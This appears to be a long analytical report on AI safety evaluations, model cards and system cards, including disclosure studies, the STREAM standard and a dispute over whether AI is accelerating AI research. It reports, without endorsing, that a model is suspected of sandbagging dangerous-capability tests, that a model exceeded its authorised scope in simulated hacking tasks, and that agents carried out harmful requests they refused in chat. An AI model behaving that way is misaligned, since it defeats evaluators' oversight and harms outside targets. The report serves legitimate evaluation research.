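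Capability scores can be wrong for the same reason if a model deliberately does worse on tests of dangerous skills. Writing in thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did this, because an outside group found much more progress in biology than OpenAI did. This is a guess, since the outside group may have asked different questions. If he is right, the study by Ren and colleagues would be hard to repeat on such models for dangerous skills, because neither score it compares would be reliable.

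### What a model says and what an agent does

A model may sincerely give good answers about a situation and still act badly in it. Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires. A test of extraversion is useful only if people who describe themselves as outgoing behave that way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that nobody has shown that language models' answers to safety questionnaires match their behavior.

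Such a questionnaire relies on two assumptions. One is that a model's answers predict what it will do once software connects it to tools. The other is that its conduct in some situations predicts its conduct in others. Evaluation awareness could undermine the second assumption, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first.

Working as an agent differs from answering a question in four ways. An agent has to notice a moral problem that a questionnaire would state. Instead of choosing from a list, it builds its own course of action from many small steps that may each look harmless. It reacts to the consequences of earlier steps, so a small mistake can grow. The software around it, which prompts it to plan and stores its memories, also changes how it reasons.

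The cited evidence varies in strength. Some of it shows that tools and planning software make models more capable. In one study, success at a number puzzle rose from about 7% to as much as 74%. But greater capability is weak evidence of whether an agent will choose to do harm. The more relevant studies found that models which usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried out the same requests when acting as agents, without any jailbreak. Another study found that standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

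MACHIAVELLI is one of the ethics benchmarks on which scores did not rise with capability, but it has also been criticised as a questionnaire because it gives the model a short description and a list of choices. A test can therefore measure something distinct from capability and still be a poor guide to how an agent behaves.

A defender of questionnaires could reply that they only have to put models in the right order. If every model behaves somewhat worse as an agent, a buyer can still use the answers to choose between them. The results from Wang and colleagues suggest that this works for some tests and not for others. Models' skill at judging records of other agents did not predict whether they would do harmful tasks themselves. Llama-3.1-8B was barely better than chance at judging the records, but had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models. (AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at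 harm as safe, so a weak model can do well without refusing.)

Resistance to jailbreaks was a much better predictor of agent safety. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) between AgentHarm safety and a test of how models responded to forbidden requests in jailbreak prompts. Asking a model to do something harmful seems to reveal more about its safety as an agent than asking for its opinion on harm. However, the uncertainty is large, and the two tests should agree to some extent because both measure obedience to harmful requests.

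Tests by the UK AI Security Institute show a gap between knowledge and conduct in a recent model, GPT-6 Astra. The institute gave the model simulated hacking tasks with a limited scope. Financial Express reports that Astra often recognised these limits while reasoning but went beyond them anyway. It might have scored full marks on a questionnaire about scope, yet it completed an attack on outside targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did so much less often when the instructions explicitly ruled out anything unlisted.

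Astra was also more capable than its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but Astra was less safe than Sol on another measure of conduct.

### Predicting harm after release

The best way to settle whether safety tests measure something separate from capability is to compare their results with what happens after release. Researchers would record models' safety and capability scores before release, count incidents during use, and see whether the safety scores predicted incidents among equally capable models. Wang and colleagues come closest to this, but the outcomes they used were other tests, and they say that none of these tests estimates harm in real use.

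Partial correlation is one way to hold capability fixed. If r with two letters stands for the correlation between two of safety score (s), good record after release (g) and capability (c), then

partial correlation = (r_sg − r_sc × r_gc) ÷ √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_gc²))

Suppose a good record correlates at 0.5 with safety scores and at 0.6 with capability. If safety scores and capability correlate at 0.8, the partial correlation between safety scores and a good record, controlling for capability, is only 0.04, so the safety test adds almost nothing. If safety scores and capability correlate at 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.42, and the test provides information that a capability benchmark would miss.

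The small number of models is a serious obstacle. With about 20 models, Wang and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take roughly 85 models, more than the number of leading models that companies release in a year. Researchers could avoid this problem by working with one developer. If the developer trained several versions of a model with equal capability but different safety training, and randomly assigned them to similar users, researchers could detect even a modest difference in incidents given enough use.

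Comparing incident counts between models also requires care. A popular model will have more incidents than an obscure one, so researchers need rates per task or per conversation. A company that monitors its product closely will find more problems than one that doesn't. A fair comparison also has to match the models' safeguards and users or adjust for differences in them.

Serious incidents are rare, so most of the data would have to come from smaller faults, such as an agent exceeding its permissions or misreporting its work. Success at predicting these faults wouldn't guarantee success at predicting serious incidents. Researchers should also analyse accidents and misuse separately, because greater capability may reduce one while increasing the other, and a combined count could hide both effects.

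## What developers put in model cards and what they leave out

Researchers can compare a model's test results with its later record only if someone has published those results, which usually appear in the model card. Almost every popular model now has a card, but its contents depend heavily on who wrote it.

### The original design

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections, meant for models that do one job. The paper includes two example cards, one of them for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

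| Section | What the developer reports | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when and how | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles on photos, help for blind people; not for detecting emotions |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Age and gender tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
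| Metrics | The measures and why the developer chose them | Four error rates |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested on | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same for training, where possible | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and each combination of groups | Error rates by age and gender |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, precautions | Photos of public figures only |
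| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | No data on skin type; only two gender categories |

The seventh section contains the disaggregated evaluation, which was the main point of the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for combinations of groups as well as for single groups, and used a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976 to show why. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, even though all the secretaries were White and all the Black factory workers were men.

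Overall, the smile detector's four error rates were between 0.04 and 0.14. But the false discovery rate (the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong) was much higher for older men, and the false negative rate (the share of real smiles that the detector missed) was higher for men as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector might not suit a diverse audience and that further training on photos of older men could help.

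As in the comment moderation example, a detector can have a different error rate for two groups just because what it detects is more common in one of them. Suppose a detector misses 10% of smiles and wrongly sees a smile on 5% of unsmiling faces, whatever the group. If 500 of 1,000 young women are smiling, it labels 475 of them as smiling, and 25 of those labels (5.3%) are wrong. If only 300 of 1,000 older men are smiling, it labels 305 as smiling, and 35 of those labels (11.5%) are wrong. A reader who has all four error rates can check whether a difference in how often the groups smile explains the gap.

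The other example card covered two versions of a program that scores comments for toxicity. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did better, so developers have to update the card with each release. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and recommended outside audits as well.

Model cards were meant to accompany datasheets, which are similar documents about data. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet explains why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reprints the datasheet questions,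 including who collected the data and how much they were paid.

### One card for a model with many uses

Almost everything in the original card depends on the model's intended use, which determines which groups the developer tests and which errors matter most. In surveillance, for instance, operators mainly want to avoid missing a face, while the people on camera want few false alarms.

The same language model may be used to mark essays and to summarise medical notes, and the groups it works less well for may differ between those uses. A developer that tested ten uses in 20 languages, for two sexes and five age bands, would have 2,000 combinations to cover. At 100 test items per combination, it would need 200,000 items, and it would still have left out race, disability and most of the world's languages.

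Mitchell and colleagues allowed developers to define intended uses broadly, so a card for a general-purpose model can still follow their format. But listing "general assistance" as the intended use doesn't help the developer choose groups or metrics for evaluation, and it gives a hospital or school little idea of whether the model suits its needs.

A model's developer could sensibly report what holds across uses, such as accuracy by language, energy use and the working conditions of the people who labelled the data, while a company that builds a hiring tool on the model tests that tool for bias in hiring. Developers would then have a reasonable excuse for leaving some bias tests out of a model card, but not for leaving out energy use or working conditions.

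### How much developers report about social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of these omissions, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They examined 186 sets of documents that developers released with new models and 183 sources published after release, mostly by third parties. They scored each on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who label data and moderate content. They chose subjects that a developer can often assess without knowing how customers will use the model.

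A source scores 0 if it reports nothing and 1 if it makes only a vague remark, such as saying that the developer checks for bias. It scores 2 for a concrete result with little explanation and 3 for a result with enough detail about the method to understand it. For environmental impact, a developer could score 1 by describing hardware from which a reader might estimate energy use.

Developers scored 0.72 on average and third parties 2.62. The gap persisted when Reuel and colleagues adjusted for organisation type, model openness and year. A developer's odds of reaching any given score were about nine times lower than a third party's for financial costs, 40 times lower for bias and 260 times lower for unequal performance (calculated from the study's log-odds ratios).

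These figures probably exaggerate the difference in effort between developers and third parties. Reuel and colleagues gave a developer 0 for every subject it omitted, but they found third-party sources by searching for evaluations of those subjects. A university team that ignored energy use therefore isn't in the energy sample and doesn't get a 0.

The study's results for documents issued at release average only about 0.55, so the 0.72 seems to include results that developers published later. If so, those later results average roughly 1.9. Like the third-party sources, they are in the sample because someone chose to evaluate the subject, so comparing 1.9 with 2.62 may be fairer. Third parties still explain their work better, but the larger problem is that developers often report nothing.

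Labour was the most neglected subject, appearing in 12.12% of developers' reports. Third parties rarely covered it either, since they depend on the developer to disclose how many people labelled the data, in which countries and for what pay.

Average scores varied widely between developers: Meta 1.18, Google 1.17, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51, Mistral 0.32 and xAI 0. The scores measure how much each developer reported, not how good its tests were. They also involve some judgement, because individual researchers assigned them, others only spot-checked them, and nobody calculated how often two scorers would have agreed.

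### Whether reporting has declined

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers have been reporting less over time, particularly about bias and the environment, but their quarterly figures don't fall steadily. The average fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the third, higher than in all but one of the previous nine quarters.

Neither figure deserves much weight alone. The third quarter included only 11 models, so one report that scored 2 on every subject instead of 0 would have raised the average by 0.18. Two such reports would account for nearly the whole rise. Combining quarters, with each weighted by its number of models, gives a steadier picture:

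| Year | Models | All seven subjects | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.59 | 0.29 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Reporting declined overall, even with the good third quarter. Most of the decline came from environmental reporting, which stayed low in that quarter, at 0.18. Bias reporting fell between 2023 and 2024 and then levelled off, while reporting on sensitive content hardly changed until 2025. Privacy reporting, which the table omits, rose from 0.06 in 2022 to 0.24 in 2025.

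Part of the decline could also come from a change in who was releasing models. Chinese developers averaged 0.31 and American ones 0.70, so a growing share of Chinese models would lower the average even if no company changed what it reported. Following one company over time avoids this problem. Meta's reporting on bias did decline, from a score of 3 for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 to no more than 1 for the four later Llama models in the study. It kept scoring 3 on the environment for nearly all of them, so the fall in environmental reporting happened elsewhere.

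### Cards on Hugging Face

Most models come from smaller developers, who publish open weights on Hugging Face with a card on the model's page. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 of these cards. More than 90% described the model's architecture, computing requirements and test metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60% mentioned bias or uses to avoid, though often without detail.

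The 100 cards are also hard to compare because they used 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 headings, and even the licence appeared under eight, so a buyer comparing ten models on bias has to read all ten cards in full.

In a separate exercise, Mamirov and colleagues scored the public documentation of 50 models, including closed ones. A program searched the web for each topic, and three language models voted on whether the documentation covered it in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. The exercise cost less than $3. The models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, hallucination (confident invention of facts) and child safety. Each of these was worth 4 points per model, or 200 in total, and the models lost 148, 124 and 116 points respectively.

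xAI and Anthropic were among the best developers in this ranking, at about 80%, although they had scored 0 and 0.51 out of 3 in the study by Reuel and colleagues. The main reason is probably that the two studies reward different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks to safety evaluation and critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Bias, privacy and energy use were worth 6% together, and labour wasn't included. The later study may also have covered newer models, and its program searched more widely than the documents issued at release. But a company can plainly be open about safety and say little about responsibility, so a single transparency score can mislead in the same way as a single safety score.

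*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% of the models had some safety content. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids. Alibaba has published such a policy for its Qwen models but doesn't mention it in their cards.

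Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words associated with 12 kinds of risk. They found words for information security in 288 cards, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 256, and for harmful bias in 183. Meta's and Google's cards used many such words, while Qwen's used few. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. They concluded that safety content depends on the developer, not on user demand.

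However, counting words is a poor way to measure safety content. The weapons list includes every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's "reasoning capabilities" counts as discussing weapons. The security list also includes "capabilities", which may be why weapons and security ranked highest. A card that mentions a "Python environment" counts as covering environmental impact, and "synthetic" counts as a reference to obscene or abusive content.

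Even when a word is relevant, counting it doesn't distinguish "we tested for bias and found these gaps" from "we have not tested for bias." Longer cards will contain more of the words, whatever their quality. These errors also make the finding about popularity less certain, because a noisy measure tends to hide a real relationship.

The finding about developers' identity is more believable because Reuel and colleagues found large differences between developers by reading the documents. The finding still partly reflects house style. A company that releases 20 versions of a model may reuse one card for all of them, so the 500 cards represent far fewer than 500 independent decisions about what to disclose.

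Chae and colleagues read the cards and made two criticisms that don't depend on word counts. Many cards warn that a model may produce harmful content but don't describe any test for it, so a reader can't tell how often it happens or under what kind of attack. Many developers also train models on text or ratings from another company's model without reporting this in a standard way, although the new model may inherit the other model's faults. They propose a replacement that covers where a model came from, who or what judged its answers during training, and how it behaved in specific cases, such as when a user disguises a harmful request as fiction.

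### Late and missing cards

Two releases in the spring of 2025 drew attention to developers' failure to publish a card alongside a new model. Google let people outside the company use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI told the publication that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card.

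Google's explanation is weak, because calling a release experimental doesn't protect the people who use it. OpenAI's is better for extreme risks, because a weaker model may add little risk. But that argument doesn't extend to responsibility, because a cheaper model may reach more people than the company's best one, and its accuracy in Swahili or its treatment of job applicants matters just as much.

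Developers also publish individual results late. In the study by Reuel and colleagues, 13% of developers' scores came from material published after release. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after the model, and environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and a large Mistral model came out between six and 18 months after release. The late reports tended to be more thorough than those at release, but by then customers had already chosen their models.

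Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all published cards for the frontier models they released in October and November 2026, so the gap did not recur in that form. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 also covered Sol, the cheaper of the two models, an improvement on how it handled GPT-4.1. But a card can still omit the important part, as DeepSeek's card for v3.2 did by not mentioning safety testing.

### Missing methods or choice

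Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who work on evaluation, five at companies and the others at nonprofits, universities and a civil society group. Some described practical obstacles. One said that most of the seven subjects had no meaningful tests and that designing new ones was extremely time-consuming. Another, at a nonprofit that rents its computers, couldn't calculate its carbon emissions because some suppliers won't reveal where their data centres are.

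Others described deliberate choices about what to test and report. A company employee said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad. An academic thought companies tested for toxic language because they understood the risk to their reputation, while bias and unequal performance were less obvious to them. The interviewers found these people through their own contacts, so the remarks show that such motives exist but not how common they are.

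Reuel and colleagues conclude from this that developers leave out environmental costs by choice, but leave out privacy and labour mainly because they lack reliable methods. They are probably right about the environment. Google's environmental reporting at release scored 0 for Gemini 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, but 2 for Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, open-weight models from the same period. If Google can estimate emissions for Gemma, it can presumably do so for Gemini. It may have commercial reasons not to, since energy figures could help rivals estimate the size of its training runs.

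Their explanation is less convincing for labour. The psychological harm that moderators suffer may be hard to measure, but their pay is easy to report, and datasheets have included a question about it for years. Google scored 3 on labour for PaLM 2 in May 2023, then 2 for Gemini 1.0, 1 for Gemini 1.5, and 0 for both Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. A lack of methods can't explain this decline, because Google had already reported on labour in more detail. The explanation is partly convincing for privacy. Google scored 3 on it for Gemini 2.5, so some kind of detailed report is feasible, but researchers still disagree about how to test for every way a model might leak personal data.

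Developers, particularly small ones, may also leave information out because writing a card takes effort. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, found that only 231 of 926 English cards for leading Hugging Face models had at least 1,000 words of description. They then had a language model write cards for 48 models from files and papers the developers had already published. Of these cards, 26 had no factual errors, and the rest typically had one faulty section each. They had selected well-documented models, so the results would probably be worse for less documented ones.

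If software can draft most of a model card quickly, lack of time becomes a weaker excuse for leaving sections out. Researchers could also use it to study why developers omit sections, by generating cards for a large sample of models and seeing which sections stay empty. A program can only reorganise what a developer has released somewhere, and Toma and colleagues found that its cards depended mostly on whether the model had a published paper. The empty sections would therefore need information that the developer either doesn't have or won't release, while any omitted sections the program could fill were missing for lack of effort.

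Finding out whether developers leave information out because they lack the methods to produce it or because they don't want to report it requires access to the company's internal records. Reuel and colleagues asked interviewees whether their organisations ran tests they didn't publish, but an auditor or embedded evaluator could check the records. If a company already has bias results or figures for moderators' pay, it chose to leave them out. If it has none, researchers could offer a ready-made test and free help to a random half of a group of developers. Reporting would rise in that half if a lack of methods had been the obstacle, and would barely change if the developers preferred not to have the results or not to publish them.

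## Whether a system card lets outsiders check its safety claims

System cards contain much more safety evidence than ordinary model cards, but most of it comes from tests that only the developer can run. To check a claim, an outsider needs to know what the developer tested, how, and what result would have changed its conclusion.

### What goes into a system card

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card comparing an early version of the model with the one it launched. The card described problems more than 50 outside experts had helped find. OpenAI had no written thresholds at the time, so readers couldn't tell which results would have stopped the release. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted thresholds later that year. Since then, both companies have had to argue in their system cards that a model is below a threshold or that its safeguards are good enough.

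Anthropic makes this argument under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines its thresholds. It tested Opus 4.8 in three areas under the policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment. Anthropic's system cards, such as the one for Opus 4.6, also cover ordinary skills, safeguards, users' wellbeing, honesty and conduct as an agent.

The Mythos 5.2 card shows how evidence led Anthropic to conclude that the model fell short of its second biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Specialists used the model in two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth metals. In each, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.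 But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model judged novelty poorly.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results and agrees with the decision, but asks what higher number would have reversed it. He asks the same about cybersecurity, where Anthropic concluded that the model could not run operations fully on its own. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks (39%) on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws. Some of the tasks are impossible, so even a perfect attacker would score below 100%. Readers can see that the scores are rising, but not how close they are to the threshold.

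For misalignment, Anthropic updated an existing eight-claim argument. It acknowledged that the model's greater skill at covert action weakened some of the claims, but held that the conclusion still had more support than it needed. Mowshowitz accepted this for now. He worried that if Anthropic judged only the changes since the last model, it would keep relying on an argument after it had stopped being credible. If risk rose by 20% with each release, it would be about six times as high after ten releases (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2), although no single card would report a large change.

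Anthropic also uses comparisons to assess models that are not its most capable. It justified its assessment of Opus 5 partly by noting that Fable 5 was more capable overall and that it had already judged Fable 5's alignment risk to be very low. This sensibly avoids repeating work, but a reader who wants to check the Opus 5 assessment also has to check the one for Fable 5.

Outsiders can check safeguards more easily, because anyone with an account can send the product harmful and harmless requests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. Users will notice if they get fewer refusals, but checking robustness takes skilled attackers. Even repeating a refusal test can be difficult, because outsiders can only test the product with its classifiers on, while Anthropic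 ran some of its tests without them.

Based on these assessments, Anthropic released the model as both Fable and Mythos, so the card has to support separate claims about the model's abilities and how well the safeguards contain them.

Some errors in a system card can be found only by someone with access to the training data. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic first said that it had trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. It later corrected the card to say that it had also trained on the public test questions, though the reported scores came from a separate set that it had not trained on. Readers could find another error by comparing two cards. The Opus 4.6 card first said that a commitment covered all future models more capable than Opus 4.5, when the original wording covered only future frontier models. Dated corrections like these at least show readers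 what has changed.

Readers can also object to a policy that a card discloses, and they don't need to rerun any tests to do so. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, describes an outcry over a passage in the Fable 5 card. The passage described hidden safeguards on requests to help develop frontier language models. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible.

OpenAI collects its cards on its Deployment Safety Hub website. Google splits its material between a short model card and a longer safety report. This suits customers who only want the basics, but anyone checking Google's safety claims needs both documents.

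Mowshowitz has compared how much the companies disclose. In thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos and Opus 4.7. In thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, he contrasted Google's brief account of testing Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150 pages on Opus 4.5, but complained that both companies described tests but withheld the results. Length is a poor guide to whether readers can check a card, as his frustration with Google's much longer report on Gemini 4 Argon showed.

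### What STREAM asks developers to report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a better guide in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and modelled the guide partly on reporting rules for medical trials. STREAM covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, with 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the developer reports | What it helps a reader judge |
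|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger in question, the scores that would suggest it or rule it out, and a sample question | Whether the test has much to do with the danger |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed | Whether the score depends on a few questions or erratic grading |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools | Whether the test drew out the model's full ability |
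| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | Whether a difference could be due to chance |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did and who they were, or another comparison | Whether a score is high or low |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would contradict it, forecasts, time allowed for analysis, and disagreements | Whether the conclusion follows from the results |

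Elicitation matters because a low score supports the claim that a model is safe. A model with dangerous knowledge can still score low if the developer gives it poor instructions or tests it with safeguards that make it refuse. Companies competing to release models may also leave little time to notice such mistakes, which is a good reason to report how long they spent on the analysis.

Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these out of the public card but give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, whose statement would appear in the card. Readers would have to trust that body but wouldn't rely only on the developer.

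STREAM grades the reporting and not the test itself, so a developer could score well by perfectly describing an irrelevant test. The standard also leaves out red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people do a task, so it wouldn't cover the exercises with biologists in the Mythos 5.2 card.

### How three cards from 2025 measured up

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers usually graded each test separately, and all three then settled disagreements together. They also let the companies comment. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The reports came out before STREAM, so the grades measure how far practice was from the new standard, not whether companies had ignored it.

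They counted 23 criteria, probably because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23, and at least one fully met eight. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would contradict the conclusion.

The figure of 16 combines the best reporting from all three companies, and the reporting on each individual test scored lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only eight of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was five of 19. Reed and colleagues chose reports with unusually detailed testing, so other companies would probably have done worse.

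An example from the o3 report shows how a missing detail can change a reader's conclusion. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models solve problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. A reader would reasonably conclude that virology skill had not improved. But when the test's makers required models to identify every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

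The second form is much harder to pass by guessing. On a question with five options, a random guess would be right one time in five on the first form, but only one time in 31 on the second, which requires the exact set of correct options. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form no longer distinguished between good models. That is plausible, though 59% would be a low score for that to happen at. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole discrepancy. The makers published their recommended method after the o3 report, so OpenAI couldn't have noted that it departed from that method.

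Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On the virology test, though, the experts had taken a harder form than Gemini had, so that comparison favors Gemini.

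For Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without giving an example. The questions might have asked for simple facts or for difficult planning, and the same score would mean very different things depending on which. With only 33 questions, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. One sample question, with dangerous details removed, would have greatly helped readers interpret the score without revealing the rest of the test.

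### Whether anyone else can reproduce a score

Missing details are common outside chemistry and biology too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that combines test results with information about the model and the benchmark. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Earlier proposals such as EvalCards and STREAM specify what to report, while this working system is designed to collect what people have already published, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form.

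The tool traces each score to a particular benchmark, subset and scoring rule. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark "MATH" to accuracy on a version called MATH-500, measured by a particular testing company. It also shows whether the developer or someone else ran the test, and flags missing settings, incomplete documentation and differences between reported scores.

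Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. These settings include the prompt wording, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, developers had provided 0.0% of these settings and outsiders 16.6%.

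The 96.5% figure includes reports that omit only one setting as well as reports that omit all of them. Some of the missing settings may also be in documents that the database doesn't include. But the gap between developers and outsiders is harder to dismiss, because it comes from paired reports.

For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported results, so readers usually have no second score to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These differences don't necessarily mean that a score is wrong, because HELM found that different prompts can produce very different scores. But without the settings, readers can't tell whether a difference comes from a legitimate choice of method, an error, or a choice that favours the model.

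### A disputed claim about faster AI research

In November 2026, Anthropic and METR published almost the same estimate four days apart, and some readers thought the estimate contradicted Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that can fully automate the company's research or double its pace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 did neither. METR also thought full automation was unlikely, so the dispute is about the doubling.

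Both estimates use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The calculation compares how fast the score rose in two periods:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

If Anthropic's models had gained 10 points a year and then 19, the acceleration would be 1.9.

| | Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 | METR's report |
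|---|---|---|
| Published | 9 November | 5 November |
| Estimate | 1.88 | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.62 to 2.28 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Subject | Whether using Mythos 5.2 doubles the pace of research | Anthropic's overall pace, including unreleased models |
| Conclusion | Below a factor of 2 | Probably about twice the earlier pace |

The conclusions use nearly the same measure but don't cover the same models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had information about three unreleased models, called Models 2, 3 and 4. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, while METR's estimate extends to the newer Model 4. METR also tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the released one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may have deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay below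 the threshold, but he has no direct evidence of this.

The unreleased models affected the estimate. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, and its card for Haiku 5.5 at about 1.7. METR got a higher figure than the Haiku card because it included newer models. Someone with data on only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Anthropic had itself reported a single jump, but in the Mythos 5.2 card it accepted that a lasting change of pace fitted the data better. Outsiders with only public scores would have had trouble finding that error.

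The threshold concerns how much AI speeds up research, which neither estimate measures directly. The index counts progress from every cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. By a simple calculation, AI alone would then have multiplied the pace by 1.72 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The same calculation for the ends of METR's confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4.

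The best estimate of AI's own effect is further below 2 than the headline figure, so Anthropic's conclusion is more defensible than its critics suggest. But the evidence doesn't justify confidence in that conclusion. When Anthropic refitted its trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. METR says that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio, and that the index is weighted towards tasks that are easy to check. It also says the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

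The wording of the policy is a bigger problem for Anthropic. The threshold applies to acceleration the company observes or expects, which is how Anthropic could declare that it had met the threshold a day after releasing Mythos 5.2. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already read the policy and METR's report as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. The card's statement could be true of Mythos 5.2 and still mislead readers about the company's position.

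METR had criticised a similar gap six months earlier. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed little risk of automating AI research. METR objected that the argument overlooked how models could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. It also questioned the use of a staff survey, because earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

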